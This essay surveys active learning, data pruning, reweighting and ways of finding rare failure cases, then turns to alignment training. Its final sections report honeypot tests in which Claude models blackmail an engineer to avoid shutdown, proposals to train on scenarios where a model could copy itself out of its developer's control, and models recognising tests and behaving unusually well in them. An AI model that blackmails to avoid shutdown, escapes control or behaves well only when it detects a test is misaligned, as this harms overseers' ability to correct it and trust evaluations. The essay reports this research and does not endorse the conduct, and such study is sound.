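Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different remedy, which groups the unlabelled inputs into clusters, labels random members of each, and then labels more from the clusters with mixed labels. If the pool consists of a few nearly pure clusters, the number of labels needed depends on the number of clusters and not on the size of the pool. However, the method can still do worse than random sampling. Suppose there are two clusters of equal size, one with 5% of its members in the minority class and the other split evenly between two classes. The method takes about ten times as many labels from the second. If dividing the first cluster further would make it perfectly pure but no division would make the second any purer, a random sample would have used the labels better.

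### When the farthest example is junk

Distance-based selection can pick examples from a group that the model is confident about, but it also tends to pick outliers. In the k-centre example, the first pick was 9. If 9 is an accidental photograph of a thumb, the label is wasted. Picking 5 first would have left the same radius of 4 and a lower average distance, 0.78 instead of 1.42, because 5.1 is close to it. The greedy rule gives an isolated example priority over a small group, and isolated examples are quite often mistakes.

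Useless examples can also come in groups. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active-learning methods, including three versions of core-set selection, on models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, none of the methods reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues tracked the probability that a model gave to each correct answer during training, and how much it varied. For some examples, the probability stayed low throughout. Many of these required reading text in the picture or knowing what a symbol meant, which the models could not learn from the data. The active-learning methods tended to select these hard-to-learn examples, and became more efficient as the researchers removed them from the pool in stages. A model can therefore learn nothing from an example even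 when it is new, uncertain and correctly labelled.

Distances also depend on the space in which we measure them. Chilamkur and Hochbaum ran greedy k-centre selection in several spaces, with random forests (ensembles of decision trees) as the classifiers. Distances between raw features weight irrelevant features as heavily as useful ones. A second space stretches the directions that best separate the known classes, but it can squash overlapping classes together. The most successful version was often the one that measured distances between the forest's predicted probabilities and multiplied them by the entropy, which favoured examples that were both different and uncertain.

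The test data was a random fifth of each dataset, so the result concerns familiar inputs. Measuring distance between the model's predicted probabilities worked best there, but it looks risky for a wooden fork. If the model gives the fork a 98% probability of being a spoon, its predicted probabilities are nearly identical to those for an ordinary spoon. The distance between the two is then close to zero and the entropy is low, so the method passes over the fork for the same reason that uncertainty sampling does.

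### How often active learning beats random choice

The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the performance of random sampling differs by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. A single random run is therefore a poor baseline for judging active learning. According to the review, active learning may do no better than random choice, or may do worse, when there are very few labels to start from, when each batch is large, or when the distribution shifts.

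In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) trained a small image network on three collections of photographs, adding 500 labeled examples per round and repeating every experiment 20 times. Active learning, which selects the examples to label, improved the average accuracy over the rounds by only 1–4% compared with random choice. Altering the training images and starting from a pre-trained network improved it by up to 60% with randomly chosen examples.

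Active learning still gave some improvement on top of those techniques. Margin sampling and two other methods consistently beat random choice, and none of the three was clearly best. Core-set selection did not, although Sener and Savarese had reported large gains from it. A pre-trained network already has a useful representation of many unusual objects, so choosing varied examples may add less. These tests used familiar kinds of photograph, so they don't measure how selection affects performance on new kinds.

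When training language models, the available examples may differ too little in usefulness for careful selection to help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied preference training, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge marks one of a pair as better, and training makes that one more likely. The active method selected the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the pairs on which the model's implied preference was strongest. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

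Oh and colleagues suggest that even a random sample of the candidates is informative because the current model writes all of them. Active selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, random selection lowered that model's scores on standard tests by an average of 9.55 points, with huge variation between runs, while active selection left them almost unchanged. The experiments covered one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

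Active selection has also clearly succeeded in some cases. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model that checks each step of a piece of reasoning did consistently better when trained on 256,000 actively selected examples than on 256,000 random ones from a pool of more than a million.

Results were more mixed in a case from car manufacturing. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) compares a model trained on about 76,000 actively chosen labels with the best model trained on random labels, which had 60,000. The mean squared error was 37% lower with active learning, but the mean absolute error was 25% higher. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so active selection apparently prevented some very bad predictions but made the typical prediction slightly worse. A team worried about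 unusual cases might well accept that trade-off. Even a model trained on 886,215 labels had a higher mean squared error than the actively trained model.

### How much of a materials database is redundant

In *On the redundancy in large material datasets*, Li, Persaud and colleagues (2023) asked how many of the labels in three fully labelled databases of calculated material properties had been worth getting. They pruned each training set in rounds until only 5% of it remained. In each round, they split the current set at random, trained a model on 80% of it, tested the model on the other 20%, and discarded the materials with the smallest test errors.

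Their active-learning procedure needs no labels in advance. It starts with a random 1–2% of the materials and repeatedly adds a batch of similar size. The best version used a committee of two models, a random forest and XGBoost, and added the materials on which their predictions differed most.

Li, Persaud and colleagues call data redundant if removing it raises the error on familiar materials by less than 10%. The highest redundancy they found was 95%, for decision-tree models trained on one dataset of band gaps, an electronic property. For formation energies, tree-based models needed 13% to 30% of the data, and the neural network ALIGNN needed 30% to 55%.

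Models trained on a tenth of the band-gap data predicted the discarded nine tenths more accurately than they predicted ordinary test materials. The researchers take this as confirmation that the discarded data held little new information. However, the result is partly a product of the procedure, which discards materials that models already predict well. The retained tenth was skewed towards rare materials, such as those with unusually large band gaps.

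Selecting data with the committee worked nearly as well as pruning. For formation energies, XGBoost needed 30–35% of the data with committee selection, 20% with pruning, and 70–90% with random selection.

The researchers then tested models on materials added in later versions of the databases. Even when models were trained on all the older data, their error on these new materials was often more than three times their error on familiar ones, and in the worst case more than seven times. Pruning 70–95% of the older data raised the error on the new materials by only about 10%. The pruned data therefore did help with new materials, but very little per example, as the moderate version of the claim predicts.

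The last comparison used data from two versions of one database, the Materials Project. Li, Persaud and colleagues trained models on a heavily pruned set from the 2021 version and on ten times as much data from the 2018 version. The two sets led to about equal performance on test materials from 2018, but the smaller set led to much better performance on those from 2021. Its advantage came from the newer database, which covered materials that the older one lacked, and not from the pruning. No selection from the 2018 materials could have added the missing kinds, just as no selection from a hydrogen-free training set could supply hydrogen compounds.

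Which examples are redundant also depends on the task. XGBoost did better with data pruned using a random forest than with twice as much randomly chosen data, so the selection also worked for a different model. But a set pruned for predicting formation energies was hardly better than a random one for predicting band gaps. A team that discards "redundant" photographs of forks might later need them to recognise the makers' marks on the handles.

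### Giving rare examples more weight

A team that already has labels for all its examples can keep them all and change how much each one counts. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) argues that the ideal training distribution is uniform, so that every part of the relevant domain is equally likely to appear.

If 99% of the photographs show steel cutlery and 1% show wooden cutlery, a recogniser that is wrong on 1% of all the photographs could be wrong on every wooden piece. If half of the photographs showed wood and the error were still 1%, it could be wrong on at most 2% of the wooden pieces. A uniform distribution limits how high the error rate can be in any one region, because no region is thinly sampled.

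Loukas and colleagues prove this for the worst test distribution that is still sufficiently diverse. They measure diversity by entropy, and γ is how far the test distribution's entropy may fall below that of the uniform distribution. If $r_u$ is the error on uniform inputs, a simplified version of their bound on the worst-case error is

$$r_{\text{worst}} \le \frac{\gamma + \log 2}{-\log r_u}$$

If the test inputs can be as concentrated as a uniform sample from half the domain, γ is log 2. An error of 1% on uniform inputs then guarantees a worst-case error of at most about 30%. The optimality proof assumes that the learner could reach the same error under any training distribution. It also does not account for the learner's built-in preferences, which mattered a great deal in the earlier sections.

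Few teams have uniform data, so Loukas and colleagues estimate the density $\hat{p}(x)$ of the training examples and weight each one by

$$w(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{\hat{p}(x)},\; \beta\right)$$

The cap β limits the damage from rare examples that are wrong. With 99 steel forks and one wooden one, uncapped weights would make the wooden fork count as much as all the steel ones together, so a wrong label on it could seriously harm the model. Capping its weight at ten times that of a steel fork would reduce its share of the total weight from half to about 9%.

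On an artificial task, training on more data from a lopsided source lowered the error on diverse test inputs. Weighting the data to correct the imbalance lowered it further, by about as much with large training sets as with small ones.

The results on real photographs were more modest. One task was to identify animals in pictures from wildlife cameras not used in training. Macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights every species equally, was 31.0 with ordinary training and 31.5 with simple rebalancing. The best version of rebalancing, which simplified the representation and estimated a separate density for each label, scored 35.5. CORAL, a method that tries to make representations alike across cameras, scored 32.8. The paper also reports higher accuracy, but its accuracy figures for the rebalanced models are identical on familiar and unfamiliar cameras, which looks like a copying error.

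In predicting wealth from satellite images of countries outside the training set, the best version only matched ordinary training overall, with a correlation of 0.78. Many of those images lay outside the range of the training data, and weighting the existing examples differently can't make up for missing ones.

A third task used coloured digits in two classes, with the usual link between colour and class reversed in the hardest test. A model trained in the ordinary way was right 10.0% of the time. Rebalancing raised this to 37.0% when the researchers combined it with a simplified representation and chose the model that had moved least from its starting point, but this was still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Loukas and colleagues also found datasets on which the density estimate was too poor for rebalancing to help.

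### Choosing text by how much a model can learn from it

All of these methods judge examples one at a time. A language model trains on billions of words from many sources, and its developers more often decide how much to take from each source. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, base that decision on epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it as the area between the training loss curve and the final loss:

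$$\hat{S} = \sum_{s} \left( L(s) - L_{\text{final}} \right)$$

Suppose we measure the loss six times during training. On repetitive text it might go 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which gives an epiplexity of 4. On random characters it stays at 5, which gives 0. On a varied collection of essays it might go 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, which gives 10. Repeating the same sentence adds nothing once the loss has flattened, and noise never adds anything. The measure therefore avoids a problem with uncertainty sampling, which would select the noise.

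The selection method, EpiSelect, fits a curve to the loss on each source during training and uses it to predict how much epiplexity further text from that source would add. If training on one source affects only the loss on that source, the predicted gain is the loss that more data could still remove, multiplied by the steepness of the curve. Sources from which the model has more left to learn then get a larger share of the next batch.

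The fitted curves also include the effect of each source on the others. By the end of training, text from a source mostly reduced the loss on the same source, with only a few strong effects on other sources. This is a rough estimate from a single kind of model, but it fits the view that a training example mostly influences how a model handles similar examples.

Su and colleagues trained models on 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain text from 30 sources. They compared EpiSelect with sampling each source in proportion to its size and with ADO, an earlier selection method that also uses loss curves. The table shows the models' average accuracy on ten language tasks, without further training on those tasks.

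| Size of model | Proportional sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million adjustable numbers | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion adjustable numbers | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The smaller model's advantage over ADO is well within the variation between runs. The larger model's advantage is clearer but only half a point, based on three runs of each method. The tasks are new in that nobody trained the models on them, but the training text came from 30 sources and may well contain similar material.

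One unplanned result came from the Pile, an older collection of 17 sources. A model trained only on the largest source, a broad sample of web pages, did better than one that used ADO to choose among all 17. Having more named sources does not guarantee more useful variety if one of them is already very broad.

Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to generate text. One copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote training text for another copy. The first copy was rewarded by how much the second copy's loss fell on all the text generated so far. After further training on seven language tasks, the second copy averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for GPT-2 without the generated text. Text from a generator that received no reward raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from epiplexity. About 2.2 of the 2.8 points came from a single task, on which the original model's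 score varied widely between runs. When both copies started from random weights instead of GPT-2's trained weights, the generated text brought no improvement.

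## Reaching rare cases and cases no collection contains

Selecting and reweighting both start from examples a team already has. If none of the 100,000 photographs in the pool shows a two-pronged wooden fork, the team has to find such a photograph elsewhere, make one, or keep photographing the same kitchens and wait for one to turn up.

Suppose such forks appear in one photograph in 100,000. The chance that 100,000 random photographs contain none is

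$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

The team needs about 300,000 photographs for a 95% chance of finding at least one instance of the rare case. To find twenty instances, the number of Swahili conversations that corrected the detector, it needs about two million photographs on average. A person who looked at each of those two million for five seconds would need about 2,800 hours.

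A model's errors on rare cases are rarer still, because the model gets some of those cases right. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of hate speech, which appears on less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, people have to check about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Those 20,000 pages also include about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

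### When the old source is still worth sampling

The examples collected so far contain some evidence about what the source has left to offer. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

$$P(\text{next example is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

where N is the number of examples and $n_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. To see why it works, take any example out of the collection and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other example shared its kind. That is true of $n_1$ of the N examples, so a randomly chosen one would have been new with probability $n_1/N$, and the next one should have about the same chance.

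Suppose the team sorts its 100,000 photographs by pattern of cutlery and finds 200 patterns that occur once. The chance that the next photograph shows an unseen pattern is then about one in 500. At five cents per label, finding each such photograph costs about $25, which may be acceptable. If only five patterns occur once, the chance is one in 20,000 and the cost is $1,000, so the team should probably look for new patterns elsewhere.

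The estimate depends heavily on how the team defines a kind. If the kinds are "fork", "knife" and "spoon", none of them occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If every individual piece of cutlery counts as a kind, nearly every photograph may be the only one of its kind, and the estimate is close to 100%. A useful definition separates pieces that a model might treat differently, but the team may not know in advance which pieces those are.

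The estimate also assumes that the photographs are independent. If a photographer takes twenty shots of every odd fork, those forks no longer count as kinds that occur once, and the estimate comes out too low. Even an accurate estimate applies only to the source that produced the examples, so it does not cover unfamiliar forks in kitchens that nobody visited. It is also a single total for all unseen kinds, so a reader cannot tell from it whether wooden forks are among them.

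### Saving unusual moments from use

A model in use receives far more inputs than anyone could label. A trigger is a rule for choosing which of them to save and send back to the developers. In a car, a trigger might save the last few seconds of video whenever the driver brakes hard but the software would have kept going, or whenever two sensors give conflicting readings of an object.

Suppose a trigger catches half of the cases that matter and fires by mistake on one ordinary moment in a thousand. A case that occurs once in 100,000 moments then makes up about one in 200 of the saved moments. Finding twenty examples of it takes about 4,000 labels instead of two million. The cars still have to pass through about four million moments, but a large fleet does that anyway.

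A general novelty detector makes a much weaker trigger. The highest-probability detector that Li, Lu and colleagues tested missed two thirds of new cases and wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones. If a detector in a car performed the same way, only one in 15,000 saved moments would contain the rare case, and finding twenty instances would still require about 300,000 labels. The detector would also miss the cases on which the model is confidently wrong.

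A trigger based on the driver's braking doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it only saves events the driver reacts to. Any trigger also can't capture an event until it happens in use, so the first recording of a dangerous event may come from an accident.

### Paying people to find confident errors

People can look for a model's mistakes before they cause damage. Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to find web pages that a classifier for hate speech or one for adult content would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each error they found. Trusted judges decided the correct labels.

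In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for the judges, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful, which were easier to find than hateful pages that it missed. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore made the two kinds of error into separate tasks and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so workers earned the most for errors it made with full confidence.

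In the final version, the classifier had misjudged 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of pages in the usual check, a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were about 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors in the random sample were on pages where the classifier had been unsure.

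These percentages slightly overstate the workers' success. Workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so the 27% doesn't count the pages they looked at and gave up on. But the search was still cheap. If checking a page costs one cent, finding a missed hateful page by uniform random sampling costs about $200, while the game paid at most 50 cents for one, plus the cost of judging.

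Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers' finds were isolated oddities. They trained a new classifier on some of the finds to tell missed offensive pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones. It did well on the rest of the finds, so the errors had patterns that a model could learn. But it did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on those did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two searches had reached different kinds of page. The researchers leave open how best to use the finds in training, and warn that giving too much weight to a model's worst mistakes can be catastrophic for learning.

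People are unlikely to look for a wooden fork unless they already suspect that material matters. To give workers a hint, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning readable rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions, then asking workers for counterexamples. For the cutlery recogniser, one rule might be "if it is brown, it is a spoon", and most people could think of a counterexample. Because the rules are only approximate, this method would not prompt workers to look for an error that no simple rule describes.

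The same incentive works for pictures. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded people for finding photographs that image classifiers got wrong. The organisers were concerned that test collections contain too few of the difficult and ambiguous images found in the real world.

### Letting a program search for errors

A program can also direct the search, although someone still has to supply the correct labels. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as guided exploration, in which an algorithm looks for a model's confident errors and obtains labels as it goes.

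In a simple search of this kind, the program groups similar inputs from among those on which the model is confident. It requests a few labels from each group, then more from the groups where it finds errors. Suppose there are three groups, in which the model is wrong on 0%, 1% and 30% of inputs, and the team can label 300 inputs. Labeling 100 from each group would find about 31 errors, while labeling 20 from each and the other 240 from the worst group would find about 78.

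The gain depends on errors being concentrated in some groups. If the model were wrong on 10% of every group, any division of the labels among the groups would find about 30 errors. Grouping by colour would help to find the wooden forks that the recogniser misclassifies as spoons, while grouping by background might spread them evenly across groups.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also automated the search for failures in their maze games by selecting high-regret levels, but the search had to start from levels the generator could produce. A program that searches a pool of photographs is likewise limited to that pool, whereas a paid worker can bring in a photograph from anywhere.

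### Generating what nobody has recorded

Developers can simulate a rare case instead of waiting for it to happen. Makers of driverless cars have long tested software in simulated traffic, and generative models now let them create scenes they have no recordings of. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, describes a system that generates camera images and matching lidar data (distances measured by laser). Its examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and snow on a road lined with palm trees.

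The system builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large, varied collection of video. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, this lets it generate situations that Waymo's cars have never faced, such as an encounter with an elephant. Engineers can also change what the car did in a scene and see what would have followed.

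A car trained or tested on generated pictures of floods may still fail in a real one, however convincing the pictures are. If the generator is wrong about how water hides a kerb, the car may learn that mistake. Checking the car's performance in real events is slow because they are rare. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a car errs in fewer than about 10% of real encounters with tornadoes, its makers would need about 30 encounters without an error.

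The best measured results for simulation come from simpler tasks, such as the cup-stacking robots that succeeded more often as training covered more simulated worlds. In such experiments, the researchers choose what varies. Waymo's engineers can ask for a simulated elephant because somebody thought of that case. A simulator with controls for lighting, table height and the number of tines could produce a million different steel forks, but no wooden ones unless somebody had added a control for the material. Without that control, the simulated photographs would be another large sample from a familiar region.

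### Training on decisions that have not arisen yet

Some cases are missing from every collection because they haven't happened, and nobody wants to wait for real examples. For instance, a capable AI assistant might have an opportunity to escape its developers' control. Alignment is the attempt to make a model act as its developers intend. Developers have often relied on alignment training in ordinary conversations to carry over to such decisions.

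Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, proposes training directly on unfamiliar cases. He used to work in a laboratory that trained a network to recognise common objects, and his example of an input far from the training data is a two-tined wooden fork seen from an unusual angle. He thinks training a model as a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when running the world is a similar leap.

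Herd would broaden the training set in two ways. The first is to include more types of decision. In one of his scenarios, a user argues persuasively that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model encounters a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions. In a third, it realises it could influence people to run the world in ways that almost everyone would prefer.

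The other approach is to vary the context in ways that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the length of the conversation and its incidental details. Herd cites *CAD2RL*, a 2016 study of robot flight in which varying the wall colours, lighting and furniture in a simulation greatly improved performance in real rooms. He expects a small share of such examples could help while requiring few extra resources, but he does not claim they would solve alignment.

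Herd also describes how the training could backfire. If developers train a model to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, and then train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power, he expects a strong reasoner to notice the conflict and decide that the conclusion was mistaken. Real training is less extreme, but it does reward several things, including solving hard problems and keeping users engaged. Examples of reasoning about goals may therefore have a lasting effect only if they agree with the rest of the training.

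### Which dimensions to broaden

One commenter on Herd's post asked how anyone could tell which dimensions matter. Anyone can see which values a set of lengths covers, but text has no natural scale. A developer could measure how poorly the model predicts a text, but the commenter considered this circular because it uses the model's own predictions to define what is unfamiliar to it. The commenter also worried that the space of possible texts is so large that covering even slightly more of it would spread the examples far too thinly.

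Herd replied that he doesn't know how to describe these spaces and doubts anyone else does. He had in mind abstract dimensions such as honesty or following instructions, which he believes language models represent. But a model may have separate representations of honesty in general and honesty when someone can check. Training that rewards honest answers could strengthen either. As with the two rules for cutlery, more examples in which someone can check would not distinguish between the two.

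By the end of the exchange, Herd had become more doubtful about complicated targets. He suggests that training a model to follow instructions may be easier than training it to balance several values, because success is easier to define.

Another commenter asked why developers who could generate good decisions for all these scenarios wouldn't use the generating process itself to make the decisions. Herd answered that training on the process's output is more efficient in use and may be harder for a capable model to ignore than written instructions. He pointed out that developers already do something similar when they train a model on answers it wrote while it was shown a set of principles.

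### Near and distant examples of good conduct

In 2026, several groups reported experiments relevant to Herd's proposal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, which are test scenarios in which a model could gain something by acting badly. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use software tools or act on its own.

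They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different collections of generated text and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots.

| Additional training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with acceptable actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
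| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Coverage does not easily explain the last row. In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, so these examples look much less like the tests than the imitation honeypots do. Yet training on them achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

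The advice conversations may have been effective for reasons other than the distance. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and conduct it intends for the model. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learns reasons from the conversations, and that these apply to its own dilemmas as well as to other people's. Enlarging the set of imitation honeypots did improve results on the honeypots themselves, but by far less per example than the advice conversations did.

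They also tested something close to Herd's second kind of broadening by adding descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to conversations containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Mixing in these versions improved behaviour in the honeypots slightly but significantly.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested transfer between subjects in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with generated conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve domains, including health, law and business. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly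 worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

In another version, all the replacement conversations were about health. That model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The effect therefore extended beyond the subject of the conversations, which counts against the idea that a model needs examples from every area where it will be used.

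Jagadeesh and colleagues then reused the twelve-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved seven, so varied situations were not enough here without the right reward. One drawback of the trait training was that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

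Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 helpful answers and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in some versions and only harassment or only illegal acts in others. The narrowly trained models were still significantly safer than the starting model, even on a kind of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

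The researchers wrote the examples to fit four sets of ethical principles. The set that did best after broad training was not always the one that did best after narrow training. A developer who picks a set by its results on familiar kinds of harm may therefore miss the one that carries over best to new kinds.

In *SIGMA* (2026), training on single exchanges about dilemmas improved safety in longer tasks where the model acts on its own, but only with some rewards. A reward based on a written specification of good conduct, used alone, made the model more harmful on a test of harmful tasks. A reward based on a scoring rubric reduced that harm but didn't help in honeypot tests. Multiplying the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

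### When the effect fades

Good examples don't always help a model in new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an experiment with three models. The first was trained on 230,000 generated documents about AI systems that choose well in difficult situations, the second on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training.

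On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two models did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the models acted on their own, all three had about the same average score. In one set of conversations, the model trained on documents about bad conduct behaved better than the one trained on documents about good conduct. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could help it learn from later training, but has no firm explanation.

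Anthropic had more success with documents. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with stories about AI systems that behave well and texts that discussed Claude's constitution. The two results are hard to compare because the models, documents and later training all differed. But the OpenAI documents mostly depicted a choice between two actions in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's described a whole character.

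Earlier training documents can also determine which rule a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about different specifications of good conduct, then gave them identical alignment training. The models came to hold different values. The later examples fitted either of two rules, but the documents had changed the starting odds between them.

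### Teaching a model to spot tests

The objection that worried Herd most was about measurement. A commenter wrote that Anthropic seemed to have tried his proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, good scores on artificial scenarios don't show how it will behave in use. The commenter thought the hard part was finding situations to hold back for testing. Once a model has been trained on a photograph of a wooden fork, that photograph can't test how the model handles unfamiliar forks.

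Some evidence supports the worry. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, found that the model recognised many of the test scenarios and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a similar assessment of Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic chose not to report that model's full honeypot results because the model often remarked that it was in a test and the suite consisted of many variants of only three scenarios.

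According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are also the only released models that Anthropic trained on imitation honeypots. That fits the objection, but it doesn't prove that this training caused the awareness, since more capable models may notice tests anyway. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on imitation honeypots.

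Herd conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired and called this really bad news for alignment. His best guess was that the training examples were too few and too similar in form, which made them easy to recognise as artificial. He thought more varied contexts should help, but he wasn't sure how much. Another commenter asked whether models ever mistake real situations for tests. Herd believed that some do. He said it would be slightly reassuring if a model assumed it was being tested whenever a decision was unusual and important, but he didn't want to count on it.

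One way to check is to test models on real conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues drew 16 of their 53 evaluations from real use of OpenAI's products. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of the 16, so the improvement was not confined to scenarios that look like tests. But the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with an implied gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gap could come from the model recognizing tests, or from one group of evaluations leaving more room for improvement than the other.

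Anthropic reports that the internal representations of its later model Claude Sonnet 5 appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The company has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.
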